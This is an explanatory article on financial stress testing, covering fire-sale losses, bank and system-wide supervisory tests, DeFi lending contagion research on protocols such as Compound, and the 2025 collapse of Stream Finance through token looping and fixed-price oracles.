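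A deeper problem with the formula is that it leaves out the buyers. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 governments by the Banque de France and the Bank of England, warns that such models assume a large group of outside investors with money to spare. This may be reasonable if only banks are in trouble, but less so if insurers and funds are too. The formula also fits sales that are small relative to market depth, and may overestimate the effect of very large ones on prices. Cont and Schaanning therefore assume that bargain hunters stop any price from falling by more than half, but that limit is a guess.

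Even with these uncertainties, losses from fire sales look too large to leave out of stress tests. *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv* (Pekárek, 2022) added fire sales to the results of the EBA's 2018 stress test and found that they increased total losses by 69%.

### From testing each bank to testing the system

Stress tests became a standard tool of supervision during the financial crisis. In early 2009, investors did not know which American banks were solvent, and the usual capital ratios had shown little sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated that the 19 largest banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank and told ten banks to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury promised to provide whatever private investors would not.

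The panic eased soon afterwards, and most of the ten raised the money privately. The test usually gets part of the credit, because it replaced rumours with figures that investors could compare. But the effect of the figures is hard to separate from that of the Treasury's promise. Without that promise, news that ten large banks were short of capital might have caused a run on them.

The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year. In 2026 it found that 32 of them could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses, with their combined capital ratio falling from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. Loan losses made up 89% of the total. Tests like this mainly measure what a recession would do to each bank's own loans. They usually hold balance sheets fixed, although banks would certainly react over one to three years, according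 to *Systemic Risk in Finance*, lecture slides by Hałaj, a stress-test expert at the European Central Bank. Hałaj adds that they tend to examine either losses or withdrawals, though each can cause the other, and to cover only one part of the financial system at a time.

The last of these gaps matters for fire sales because funds, insurers and banks own many of the same bonds. Researchers at the Bank of England and University College London found that ignoring these shared holdings can lead to severe underestimates of fire-sale losses, according to Finadium, a trade publication.

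Plans that work for one firm can fail when all firms carry them out at once. In a 2024 test of European insurers, every insurer could find enough cash to pay customers who cancelled their policies, but each had calculated its proceeds without knowing what the others would sell. Together they planned to sell a net €306 billion of assets in one quarter, when in normal conditions they would have bought €93 billion. The sales would have equalled about 4% of trading in European bonds, according to ACPR, AMF and Banque de France's *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026).

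British pension funds had set off a real fire sale two years earlier. Many had used derivatives and borrowed money to protect themselves against changes in interest rates and inflation, with British government bonds (gilts) as collateral. When gilt prices fell sharply in September 2022, the funds had to provide more collateral at once. They raised the cash by selling gilts, which lowered prices further and led to new demands for collateral. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying gilts.

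In June 2023 the Bank of England launched a stress test called the system-wide exploratory scenario. More than 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers took part. The scenario lasted ten days and included the default of a mid-sized hedge fund. Each price moved no further than it had in some past ten-day period, but the combined moves were severe enough that most participants would have to act. Each participant told the Bank what it would do, so the Bank could compare the plans instead of assuming that everyone would follow a formula.

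The results, published in November 2024, showed that many participants misjudged how others would behave. They overestimated how much extra collateral clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, would demand from them. They also overestimated how much they could borrow in the repo market, where firms take out short-term loans against bonds. Overestimating borrowing is the more dangerous mistake, because a firm that cannot borrow the cash it was counting on may have to sell bonds instead. Some participants changed their own stress tests afterwards, and the Bank used the findings to support a discussion paper on the central clearing of gilt repo.

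France's first system-wide test began in 2025. Its organisers are the ACPR (the bank and insurance supervisor), the AMF (the markets regulator) and the Banque de France. Participants include all of France's globally important banks, insurers with two thirds of the French life insurance market, and ten asset management groups with €1.3 trillion of funds in the test.

The scenario also lasts ten business days. European shares fall by 31% in the first three days, then recover slightly to end 25% down. Life insurance customers withdraw 1% of insurers' reserves in two weeks, compared with 4–5% in a typical year. ACPR, AMF and Banque de France describe the scenario's severity as 1 in 500, or about the worst two weeks in twenty years. The G7 report puts it at 1 in 1,000.

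Unlike in the British test, the organisers gave no reason for the fall in prices, because they wanted firms to react as they would in a real crisis, when nobody knows the cause or how long it will last. Participants could use existing central bank facilities, including emergency loans, but had to assume that the authorities would provide no extraordinary support, such as cutting interest rates, creating new facilities or relaxing rules. Otherwise every firm could have answered that the central bank would rescue the market, making the exercise useless.

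The test has two rounds. In the first, firms report what they would sell, when and why, and which clients or counterparties they would stop lending to. The authorities check whether the answers are consistent, for example whether a bank plans to lend to an insurer that expects to borrow from it. They also add up the planned sales of each type of asset and compare the total with how much the market could absorb. In the second round, they can tell firms how far the combined sales would move prices, perhaps estimated with a method like Cont and Schaanning's, and ask what each would do then. The system is probably stabilizing if firms now plan fewer sales, but it may be in a spiral of falling prices and further selling if they plan more.

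The second round was due to take place in June and July 2026, with a final report at the end of the year. The results will not affect any firm's capital requirements. This encourages firms to be honest, but they may also take less care over their answers than with compulsory reports, as Banque de France and the Bank of England acknowledge. Foreign hedge funds and other important traders are not taking part, so the authorities have to model their behaviour.

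### Firms that passed and then failed

Several firms have done well in official stress tests shortly before they collapsed. Irish banks passed a European test in July 2010. That November, Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, including €35 billion for its banks, according to Next Finance's *Recalling the stress tests published in July 2010*.

The bad scenario in the next European test, in July 2011, lowered the banks' combined capital ratio from 8.9% to 7.7%, and only eight fairly small banks fell below the 5% pass mark, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). Dexia, a large French-Belgian bank, passed with a ratio of 10.4%. In October the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it, and agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

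One reason was that the test measured capital. Dexia had a high capital ratio, but its most urgent problem was a shortage of cash. It had financed long-term bonds and loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing.

The test was also lenient on government debt, the asset that worried lenders most. According to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), the scenario reduced the value of government bonds in banks' trading books, which hold assets they expect to sell. For bonds that banks planned to keep, it only increased the provisions for possible losses. Banks planned to keep most of their government bonds, so the test did not measure what a large default would do to them. A European regulator would have found it awkward to publish a scenario in which European governments defaulted. In October, Jenkins (2011) reported in the *Financial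 Times* that the EBA was retesting the banks with a large writedown of the weaker countries' debt, and that the shortfall could reach €200 billion. The EBA's final figure in December was about €115 billion.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had their own stress test. From 2002, their regulator used a detailed model to calculate how much capital they would need to survive a ten-year scenario that included a fall in house prices and large changes in interest rates. Both companies still met this requirement in mid-2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

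The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found two main causes of this failure in a 2015 study. The regulator never updated the model's estimates of how often borrowers default, even as lending standards changed, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. Either mistake alone would have made the predicted losses much too low. Neither the model's complexity nor its publication made it accurate. Publishing a formula can even make matters worse, because firms can work out which risks it underestimates and take more of them.

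A scenario can also be severe in the wrong direction. In February 2023, after a year of steep rate rises, the Federal Reserve published its main scenario for that year's test, a deep recession in which interest rates fell. In March, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors had rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet part of the annual test, but even if it had been, the scenario's falling rates would have raised the value of its bonds.

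### The case for stress tests

Supporters reply that a stress test is not a forecast, and that a bank that survives one scenario may still fail in another. This is a fair point, but it does not excuse supervisors who present a pass as proof of safety. It is also a reason to use several scenarios, or to work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it, which supervisors call reverse stress testing.

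A better defence of stress tests is that they have made banks hold more capital. American banks' common equity rose from about 5% of their assets at the end of 2006 to about 9% at the end of 2024. New capital rules explain part of the increase, but the annual tests were probably a major cause, because a bank that does badly in the Federal Reserve's test has to hold more capital. Extra capital helps even if the next crisis looks nothing like the scenario tested. In Cont and Schaanning's model, it also lets a bank take larger losses before it has to sell assets, which protects other banks too.

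The record of failures may also make the tests look worse than they are, because it omits banks that raised capital in time after a test revealed their weakness. Such cases are difficult to count, so nobody knows how many failures the tests have prevented.

Finally, a test can be useful even if its official conclusion is wrong. The EBA published its stress test results in July 2011 along with how much government debt each bank held, by country. Investors could apply their own writedowns to these figures. Greenwood and colleagues used them to estimate the fire-sale losses that the official test had left out, as did Cont and Schaanning.

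## A stress test of the Compound lending protocol

Every deposit and loan in a DeFi lending protocol is recorded on a public blockchain, so researchers can test the protocol without waiting for a supervisor to publish data. In *Contagion in Decentralized Lending Protocols*, Tovanich, Kassoul and colleagues (2023) used these records to run a bank-style stress test on version 2 of Compound. Their data include the daily positions of 422,459 users in 19 pools from January 2020 to June 2023.

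### A balance sheet for each pool

Compound keeps a separate pool for each token. A user can deposit ether in one pool and use it as collateral for a loan from another, such as the USDC pool. Tovanich and colleagues treat each pool as a bank and each of these loans as a debt between two pools. The pool holding the collateral is the debtor, because that collateral covers the loan if the borrower does not repay it.

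Consider again the borrower who deposits 10 ETH worth $30,000 and borrows 20,000 USDC. The ether pool now owes the USDC pool $20,000. The other $10,000 of collateral goes into the ether pool's buffer, which can back the loan if the price of ether falls. Suppose that someone else has deposited $15,000 of ether without borrowing, and that the USDC pool has $25,000 of deposits and $500 of reserves from interest it has kept. The balance sheets are then:

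| | Ether pool | USDC pool |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the pool | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Reserves | 0 | $500 |
| Claims on other pools | 0 | $20,000 |
| **Total assets** | **$45,000** | **$25,500** |
| Deposits not used as collateral | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Debts to other pools | $20,000 | 0 |
| Buffer | $10,000 | 0 |
| **Net worth** | **0** | **$500** |

Many borrowers use several kinds of collateral for several loans, and Compound does not assign particular collateral to particular loans. The researchers therefore divide each loan across the borrower's collateral in proportion to its value. Suppose a user has two thirds of their collateral in ether and one third in bitcoin, and borrows 12,000 USDC and 6,000 DAI, another stablecoin. The ether pool then owes $8,000 to the USDC pool and $4,000 to the DAI pool. Many bank simulations similarly spread each bank's loans evenly, but here the assumption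 applies only within one user's account, so it involves much less guesswork.

### What had to change from the interbank model

A bank simulation starts from each firm's whole balance sheet. Borrowers on Compound are pseudonymous, and nobody can draw up a whole balance sheet for a wallet address, so the researchers study pools instead.

Loans are also over-collateralised. Unlike a creditor in the Eisenberg–Noe model, a Compound pool therefore loses nothing when a borrower goes bankrupt, as long as the collateral covers the loan and the liquidator's bonus.

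Finally, liquidation is automatic and loans have no due date. Eisenberg and Noe calculate payments on debts that all fall due together, whereas the Compound simulation runs in repeated rounds. In each round, liquidators repay loans with a health factor below 1, unless the bonus would not cover the transaction fee. The simulation then recalculates every pool's balance sheet, and any pool that now fails sets off more liquidations.

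In the simulation, a pool defaults when it stops paying withdrawals. This happens only if its net worth is negative, which the researchers assume will cause a run, and depositors are free to withdraw more than the pool's tokens and reserves. A pool with negative net worth can avoid default because users cannot withdraw collateral that backs a loan.

If ether falls to $1,900 in the example, liquidators repay about $18,095 of the loan and take all the collateral, leaving $1,905 unpaid. The USDC pool then has $23,595 of tokens and reserves against $25,000 of deposits, so it defaults. The ether pool's assets have lost more than a third of their value, but it stays solvent because it owes its depositors ether rather than dollars.

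### Which pools fail and which bring down others

Compound held more assets on 7 September 2021 than on any other day in the data. Most deposits were in five pools: ether, wrapped bitcoin (a token on Ethereum that tracks bitcoin), and the stablecoins USDC, USDT and DAI. Most debts between pools were owed by the ether and bitcoin pools to the stablecoin pools, because most borrowers used cryptocurrencies as collateral to borrow stablecoins.

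Other users borrowed from the same pool in which they had deposited, or borrowed one stablecoin against another. This could be profitable, even though borrowers pay more interest than depositors earn, because Compound was giving its users COMP, its governance token.

In the first test, the researchers made one pool fail at a time and stopped counting deposits in it as collateral. Failures of the ether and bitcoin pools did the most damage because these pools held most of the collateral. Failures of stablecoin pools could spread to other stablecoin pools through users who had borrowed one stablecoin against another. The USDT pool was an exception because Compound did not accept USDT deposits as collateral. Most cascades ended after one or two rounds, and all ended by the third. Losses shrank in later years as the pools built up reserves.

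Giving deposits in a failed pool no value as collateral is harsh, because a pool that has stopped withdrawals may still own most of its assets. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, creditors would get a share of those assets.

In the second test, the researchers lowered the prices of ether and bitcoin. Stablecoin pools were the most likely to fail, mainly because their utilisation was high and most of their loans had cryptocurrency as collateral. The USDT pool was the weakest. Prices had to fall by 50% or more to endanger the protocol.

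The pools most likely to fail are therefore different from those whose failure would do the most harm. A crash in ether's price is more likely to bring down a stablecoin pool than the ether pool. The worst cascades in the first test would probably need another cause, such as a flaw in the ether pool's code.

The 50% figure may be too reassuring. Liquidators in the simulation can sell any amount of collateral without lowering its price, so there are no fire sales. The simulation also lowers only the prices of ether and bitcoin, although cryptocurrencies tend to fall together. On the other hand, borrowers cannot add collateral, and prices fall all at once, before any liquidator can act. It is hard to tell which of these assumptions matter more, but leaving out fire sales seems the most serious omission, given how much they added to losses in the bank models.

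The results also depend on the date. By the end of 2022, after cryptocurrency prices had fallen, many users had switched to USDC as collateral, and a failure of the USDC pool had become a major threat. A test based only on data from September 2021 would have missed this threat.

The order in which liquidators take collateral and repay loans made little difference on most days. The same pools failed in 96.7% of cases whether Tovanich and colleagues assumed that liquidators started with the largest items or took everything in proportion. But on 13 March 2022, a failure of the DAI pool spread to no other pool under the first rule, while under the second it caused the USDC pool to fail, followed by several pools that relied on USDC.

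### An earlier simulation with limited daily sales

Three years earlier, when all of DeFi held about $700 million, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020) ran a simpler test in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, modelled on those of central banks. They invented a protocol instead of using a real one's accounts. It has between $100 million and $400 million of debt, ether collateral worth 150% of the debt, and a reserve of a million tokens that start at the same price as ether, about $220. At first it can sell only 30,000 ETH a day, and in some versions this limit shrinks by up to 1% a day.

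The researchers simulated 5,000 paths for the price of ether over 100 days, based on its volatility since the start of 2018, and studied the path on which the collateral ran short soonest. The protocol survived this path with $100 million of debt. When the debt was $400 million and the reserve tokens tended to fall along with ether, its assets were worth less than its debts after 19 days.

The amount of debt matters partly because a larger debt takes longer to repay. Selling 30,000 ETH a day at $220 each would raise $6.6 million a day. At that rate, repaying $100 million would take about 15 days, and repaying $400 million would take about 61 days, even if the price never fell.

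The stress test uses the worst of 5,000 simulated paths, which was not meant as a forecast. The model behind the simulation assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, but the researchers found that ether's actual returns did not, so real crashes could be worse.

A better test would include the time it takes to sell collateral, as Gudgeon and colleagues do, and use real accounts, as Tovanich and colleagues do. A 50% fall in ether is also less extreme over a longer period. With the volatility that Gudgeon and colleagues measured, about 5% a day, it would be almost 14 standard deviations in one day but only about 2.5 over a month. Liquidators would have time to act during a month-long fall if they could find enough buyers. Neither simulation accounts for sales lowering the price, and doing so would require an estimate of market depth like Cont and Schaanning's.

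Gudgeon and colleagues also found a danger that balance sheets don't show. In February 2020, anyone with about $27.5 million of voting tokens could have taken control of Maker, then the largest DeFi protocol, and stolen roughly $500 million of collateral. After they reported this, Maker introduced a 24-hour delay before new rules take effect. A crash and a takeover could reinforce each other, because a crash would probably make voting tokens cheaper.

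### Who holds whose tokens

Contagion can also spread between protocols when one holds tokens that another issued. In *DeXposure*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025) mapped these links for about 4,300 protocols on 602 blockchains from 2020 to 2025. They started from each protocol's total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets deposited in it. They then matched each token to its issuer using public lists, their own knowledge and similarities between written descriptions.

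The network grew from 388 nodes and 516 links at the start of 2021 to 11,087 nodes and 69,710 links at the start of 2025. A standard index of its centralisation rose from 0.60 to 0.74. In 2025 the best-connected tenth of the nodes had about two thirds of all connections.

Wu and colleagues estimate the links between protocols from changes in the dollar value of real holdings, so a fall in a token's price can look like a withdrawal. Some of the totals are also implausible. They report that exposures in one sector shrank by about $1.47 trillion in the week in May 2022 when the stablecoin issuer Terra collapsed. This is far more than DeFi has ever held, and the largest net change they list for a single protocol in that sector that week is $5.5 billion. The dataset is probably more useful for finding which protocols are connected than for estimating what they could lose.

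*Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2025) measures actual holdings in a newer kind of DeFi lending. Depositors put money into funds called vaults, and outside managers called curators decide which loans the vaults make. The curators in the study managed about $7.27 billion, including about $2 billion managed by Gauntlet.

A bad loan in one vault does not directly cost depositors in another, but if two vaults lend through the same pool, large withdrawals by one can leave the other unable to withdraw. Zbandut and Goldstein therefore calculated how much each pair of curators had invested in the same pools, as a share of the smaller curator's assets. The most central curators in this network were B Protocol and Block Analitica, which are only mid-sized, so a supervisor who watched only the largest curators could miss them.

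Zbandut and Goldstein also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how far each protocol relies on a single blockchain. On their scale, 1 means that all its assets are on one chain:

| Protocol | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Late summer or autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Morpho | 0.80 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Euler | 0.90 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Maple | about 1 | about 1 |

Aave's score of 0.60 is roughly what it would get if three quarters of its assets were on Ethereum and the rest were spread across other chains. Morpho and Euler became less concentrated as they expanded to new chains, so an outage on one chain would now affect a smaller share of their assets.

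However, expanding to more chains can create new links. Many tokens reach other chains through bridges, programs that typically lock a token on one chain and issue a claim to it on another. If hackers steal the locked tokens, the claims lose their backing, and loans secured by them can become bad debt.

In *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking*, Sevim and Torres (2026) studied this risk for a token built on several layers of claims. People who stake ether pledge it as a security deposit for helping to run Ethereum. Restaking pledges the same ether to other services as well, which earns extra income but adds ways to lose the ether. Liquid restaking protocols issue tradeable tokens for this ether, which owners can use elsewhere in DeFi, for example as collateral. Restaking protocols held more than $28 billion in October 2025.

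Sevim and Torres traced where one of these tokens, Renzo's ezETH, had gone. They concluded that the amount on other chains was too small to endanger staking and restaking as a whole. That conclusion applies only to Renzo, which held $1.55 billion and was active on 12 chains. Ether.fi, the largest liquid restaking protocol, held $11.2 billion, and Kernel DAO was active on 16 chains. Sevim and Torres also worked through two hypothetical scenarios and a stress test, which assume that a large number of tokens are compromised and that a DeFi protocol's program fails.

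### What moves together

*Systemic Risk in DeFi* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures correlations instead of holdings. It sorts more than 5,000 protocols into 70 types, such as lending and insurance, and calculates how strongly daily changes in TVL were correlated between types in overlapping 120-day periods from January 2021 to October 2025. Its Correlation Fragility Indicator combines four measures of how strong and widespread these correlations are.

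High values of the indicator tended to precede larger swings in DeFi's total TVL over the next 7, 14 and 30 days, even after the researchers allowed for its earlier swings. The indicator may be useful as an early warning, but it does not identify contagion. If two types of protocol both hold ether, a fall in its price lowers the TVL of both, even if the two are not linked. When Zhang and colleagues used a method that removes market-wide movements, they got a very different series.

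They also ranked the types by how much the indicator would fall without them. Insurance came second, although it was only 30th by TVL, while lending, the largest type, came seventh. Trouble at a few small insurance protocols seems unlikely to do more damage than trouble in lending. In a further test, removing the ten highest-ranked types lowered the indicator by 1.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for ten random types. This only weakly supports the ranking, because the researchers had used almost the same calculation to produce it.

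Zbandut and Goldstein also calculated correlations between declines in different curators' assets. The correlation was 0.80 for Gauntlet and Block Analitica but −0.49 for Gauntlet and Yearn. These figures combine price changes with deposits and withdrawals, so they are less direct evidence of a link between curators than investments in the same pool.

In *Interoperability Effects*, Sevim (2026) compared lending with the amount of money crossing bridges, using 807 days of data on 15 lending protocols, 53 bridges and 9 blockchains. On layer-2 networks, which are built on top of Ethereum and are cheaper to use, a 1% increase in bridge traffic was associated with a 0.09% increase in lending protocols' TVL. On Ethereum itself, it was associated with a 0.06% decrease in the main regression but a 0.05% increase in a separate regression for Ethereum alone. Because its sign changes between regressions,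 the Ethereum result is not a good basis for a risk model. Sevim found no significant relationship between bridge hacks and TVL, but the data include only five days with hacks, so this is little evidence that hacks are harmless.

### What public ledgers do not show

Tovanich and colleagues argue that public blockchains allow far more precise monitoring of systemic risk than traditional finance does. This seems right for loans within one protocol, because anyone can look up every loan on Compound and recalculate the pools' balance sheets each day.

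But the ledger shows accounts rather than their owners. A large investor may have many wallets, and one wallet may belong to an exchange that holds money for thousands of customers, so Bertomeu and colleagues considered it infeasible to work out individual investors' net positions. A hundred borrowers who look unrelated could be one fund, and all their loans could fail together. A stress test could also overstate the risk, because a borrower who seems close to liquidation may have plenty of money in another wallet.

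Debts outside the blockchain are invisible too. A fund might borrow dollars from a bank, buy ether and deposit it on Compound. If the bank demanded repayment, the fund might have to withdraw the ether at once, with no warning on the ledger. Some vaults also lend to borrowers outside DeFi. Zbandut and Goldstein mention recent cases in which such borrowers defaulted and the vaults' published values took weeks to reflect the loss.

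Withdrawals appear on the ledger only after they happen, so anyone simulating a run has to guess what depositors will do. Tovanich and colleagues assume that depositors run once a pool's net worth is negative. Real depositors may run earlier, because of a rumour or because utilisation is approaching 100%. A pool with no bad loans could then stop paying withdrawals, although it would count as safe in the simulation. The Bank of England dealt with this problem by asking firms what they would do in a crisis, but researchers cannot survey the owners of 422,459 wallets in the same way.

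## The collapse of Stream Finance in November 2025

Stream Finance was a DeFi investment fund that kept some of its money on public blockchains and some outside them. People deposited USDC and received a token called xUSD, on which Stream advertised a return of 18% a year. Aave was paying 4.8% on USDC at the time, according to Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble*. Stream attributed its returns to "market-neutral" trading, which aims to make money whether prices rise or fall. By early November 2025, one xUSD was worth about $1.26.

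Late on 3 November, Stream Finance (2025) announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of its assets, and froze withdrawals and deposits. xUSD had already started to fall that day, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Stream Finance halts activity after $93 million loss*. The token soon dropped as low as $0.16.

Elixir, which issued a stablecoin called deUSD, failed next. It had lent Stream $68 million, about 65% of deUSD's backing, according to Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop*. Sentora put the loan at 45% of deUSD's market value. Both Chaos Labs and Sentora sell services to DeFi firms. Elixir shut deUSD down on 6 November. By then it had redeemed the tokens of 80% of holders other than Stream, and Stream held about 90% of the remaining supply, roughly $75 million (Elixir, 2025).

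The damage also reached Morpho, Euler and Silo, protocols that let outsiders set up separate lending markets. Some of those markets had accepted xUSD as collateral.

### How looping multiplied the debt

Looping means borrowing against an asset to buy more of the same asset. An investor deposits a token as collateral, borrows stablecoins, buys more of the token, deposits that too and borrows again. The limit is the loan-to-value ratio, the most that a borrower can take out per dollar of collateral. With a ratio of 0.9, an investor who starts with $100 can borrow $90, then $81 against the tokens bought with the $90, and so on:

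| Number of loans | Tokens held | Debt | Tokens ÷ original stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $190 | $90 | 1.9 |
| 4 | $410 | $310 | 4.1 |
| 10 | $686 | $586 | 6.9 |
| No limit | $1,000 | $900 | 10.0 |

Each loan is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the total approaches a maximum:

largest position = stake ÷ (1 − loan-to-value ratio)

A ratio of 0.9 allows up to ten times the original stake, and 0.8 allows five times.

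Looping is profitable as long as the tokens earn more than the interest on the loans. If the token yields 10% and borrowing costs 5%, an investor with the maximum position earns $100 a year and pays $45 in interest, a return of 55% on the original $100. If the borrowing rate rises to 12%, the same investor loses $8 a year. If the token's price falls by 10%, the investor loses the entire $100. Many DeFi investors accept these risks, and Dune, a data firm, describes loops of up to five times on Morpho.

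Stream's version was more dangerous because Stream issued the token it was borrowing against. Someone who loops ether has to buy it from a seller, who keeps the money, whereas Stream could create new xUSD itself and reuse the borrowed dollars.

On 28 October, a week before the collapse, Schlag described how this worked. Schlag is the pseudonymous head of Yearn, which competes for the same deposits. Stream converted USDC into deUSD, borrowed against the deUSD and used the loan to create more xUSD. Elixir lent USDC through a Morpho market in which Stream was the only borrower and xUSD was the collateral. According to Omelchenko, Schlag calculated that $1.9 million of USDC had produced about 14.5 million xUSD.

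In the same week, an anonymous trader called CBB estimated that Stream had $170 million of assets supporting $530 million of borrowing. *The xUSD collapse*, published by CoinShares, which sells crypto investment products, describes this as leverage of over four times. The two amounts total $700 million, or 4.1 times $170 million, which is the same leverage as four loans at a ratio of 0.9. Rekt's *The Loop Contagion*, an article by an anonymous author, gives Stream's own figures as $520 million invested and $160 million of user deposits.

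These figures help explain how a $93 million loss could endanger a much larger amount of debt. The loss was about 18% of Stream's investments but 58% of its users' deposits. Stream had presumably borrowed the $360 million of its investments that deposits did not fund. If all its investments had been independent of Stream, such as Treasury bills, it would have had $427 million left after the loss, enough to repay every lender. But Stream was the largest holder of its own token, and it held most of all deUSD, which was backed largely by a loan to Stream. Once people doubted Stream, both tokens lost their value, and so did the collateral for its loans.

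The usual estimate is that Stream owed DeFi lenders $285 million. Trevee, a protocol with about $14 million at stake, put Stream's borrowing at $283 million, according to DL News' *How the Stream Finance debacle affected the rest of DeFi*. The largest amounts in ForkLog's breakdown are $123.6 million owed to TelosC, $68 million to Elixir and $25.4 million to MEV Capital. The breakdown adds up to only about $256 million, so it is probably incomplete. The $285 million estimate covers debts rather than final losses, and Stream had taken on much of this debt before anyone announced a loss.

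### Prices that could not fall

A crash in the price of collateral normally triggers liquidations, but in several markets the oracles did not register the crash. According to CoinShares, Euler's markets on the Plasma blockchain held $107 million of xUSD as collateral at a fixed price of $1.27. Tiger Research's *Collapse of the Defi Jenga* describes a market used by MEV Capital in which someone had to update the price by hand, and it stayed at $1.26. Rekt reports that Euler said its xUSD feed read prices from a contract. None of these methods tracked the market price of xUSD.

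Curators had a reason to choose fixed-price oracles. If few people trade a token, one large sale or faulty reading can move its reported price far from its real value and cause sound loans to be liquidated. In May 2025 an oracle briefly valued deUSD at $1.03, which caused more than $500,000 of liquidations on Euler among users who had borrowed deUSD. A fixed price prevents such liquidations, but it is safe only while the issuer is solvent.

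Suppose a borrower deposits 100 xUSD and borrows $110, with a liquidation threshold of 0.9. At the oracle's price of $1.27, the health factor is 1.04, so nobody can liquidate the loan. At a market price of $0.26, the health factor would be 0.21.

Interest would eventually push even the first figure below 1. Borrowing rates reached 75% a year, and at that rate it would take less than a month. But a liquidator who then repaid $100 would receive $105 of xUSD at the oracle's price, assuming a 5% bonus. That is about 83 tokens, which would sell for only about $21 on the market. No trader would accept that loss, so the bad loan would stay open and keep growing.

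The oracles were also hard to correct. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes Morpho's market design as immutable, so a curator could stop lending in a market but could not change its oracle.

Accurate prices would have prevented new loans against overvalued collateral. On Compound, the oracle valued deUSD at $1.06 while it was trading between $0.86 and $1. With a loan-to-value ratio of 0.9, a trader could buy a token for $0.86, borrow $0.95 against it and never repay. Tiger Research reported that traders exploited this gap. Gauntlet, Compound's risk manager, responded by halting withdrawals in the main stablecoin markets, and about forty hours later deUSD was worth nothing. Even with accurate prices, some lenders would have lost money, because liquidators would still have needed buyers for more than $100 million of a collapsing token.

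The losses fell mostly on people who had deposited stablecoins in vaults that lent against xUSD or deUSD. One of MEV Capital's vaults recognised bad debt of 3.6% on 12 November, according to Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025). Yei Finance had about $8.6 million of bad debt from a token based on deUSD, and its team promised to cover the debt.

Stream held $75 million of deUSD and owed Elixir $68 million. Elixir stopped redemptions so that Stream could not cash in its deUSD while leaving the loan unpaid. This protected other holders but hurt lenders who had accepted deUSD as collateral. Inabinet reports in *Elixir Launches USDC Recovery Portal for Lenders Impacted by Stream Insolvency* that Elixir had promised all remaining holders a dollar per token, but later offered these lenders about 80% of their money in return for giving up legal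 claims.

Stream's own creditors had to wait longer, and in May 2026 its liquidators were still considering how to recover money for them, according to Inabinet's *Bankrupt Yield Fund 'Stream Finance' Commences Liquidation Process*. Rekt cites an estimate of $79 million in remaining assets, or about 28 cents for each dollar of the $285 million.

### Why several curators held the same token

Many of the lenders had left the decision to their vault's risk curator, who chooses which collateral to accept, which oracle to use to value it and how much to lend against it. The curator keeps part of the income in return. Zbandut and Goldstein found that this share averaged less than 3% of fees at Steakhouse and Yearn, about 9% at MEV Capital and 16% at R7.

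A curator who keeps 10% of the interest on $100 million earns $500,000 a year if the loans pay 5%, and twice that if they pay 10%. If the loans go bad, the depositors bear the loss. Bankless, a crypto publication, argues that this created moral hazard, an incentive to take risks at someone else's expense. Competition probably strengthened that incentive, because many depositors compare vaults by their advertised return and know little about their risks. A curator who refused to lend against xUSD might have lost customers to one who accepted it.

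Each curator's exposure could also look small on its own. MEV Capital's $25.4 million exposure was about 3% of the $915 million that Zbandut and Goldstein estimate it managed. But Varlamore, Re7 and others had made similar loans, and Stream could not repay them all.

Chaos Labs criticises the curators for failing to limit these loans as the risks grew, though it sells risk management and so has a commercial interest in this argument. Stani Kulechov of Aave argued that curators take excessive risks to stand out, and that one large failure can damage trust in all of DeFi. Aave uses shared pools with one set of rules, and a run tested this design in April 2026. Paul Frambot of Morpho replied that vaults are like investment funds, some of which do badly. Tiger Research objects that Morpho's team had approved every vault shown on its website, including some that relied on xUSD.

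Separate vaults limited the bad debt but did not prevent withdrawals. Deposits managed by curators fell from about $10.3 billion to $7.5 billion. This drop was almost ten times Stream's estimated debt, although lower token prices may explain part of it. Sentora reports utilisation near 100% in the affected markets.

### What set off the run

Accounts differ on why Stream collapsed. Omelchenko emphasises a run that began on 3 November, when hackers stole $128 million from Balancer, a decentralised exchange. Depositors did not know which other protocols the hack might affect, and many rushed to withdraw from Stream. Tiger Research also describes a run after the hack, but considers Stream already insolvent by then.

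Stream's original founders give a different account in a lawsuit they filed in December 2025. They allege that the fund manager could not meet a demand for more collateral on a personal loan during the crypto crash of 10 October, and used Stream's money to cover his losses. According to DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner*, they also say he admitted the loss on 2 November, the day before the Balancer hack.

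The founders have an interest in this account. They handed Stream to a new operator in January 2025. The Defiant's *Stream Files Lawsuit Against Operator ‘0xlaw’ Over $93 Million Loss* quotes a specialist in crypto claims who says the founders could be liable if Stream already owed depositors more than it had when they handed it over. The operator blames the fund manager and denies knowing about the loss until shortly before the announcement.

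If the founders are right about the date of the admission, the Balancer hack cannot have caused the $93 million loss, though it may have determined when Stream ran out of cash. Stream may therefore have been insolvent for more than three weeks before it became illiquid, and it kept taking deposits during that time.

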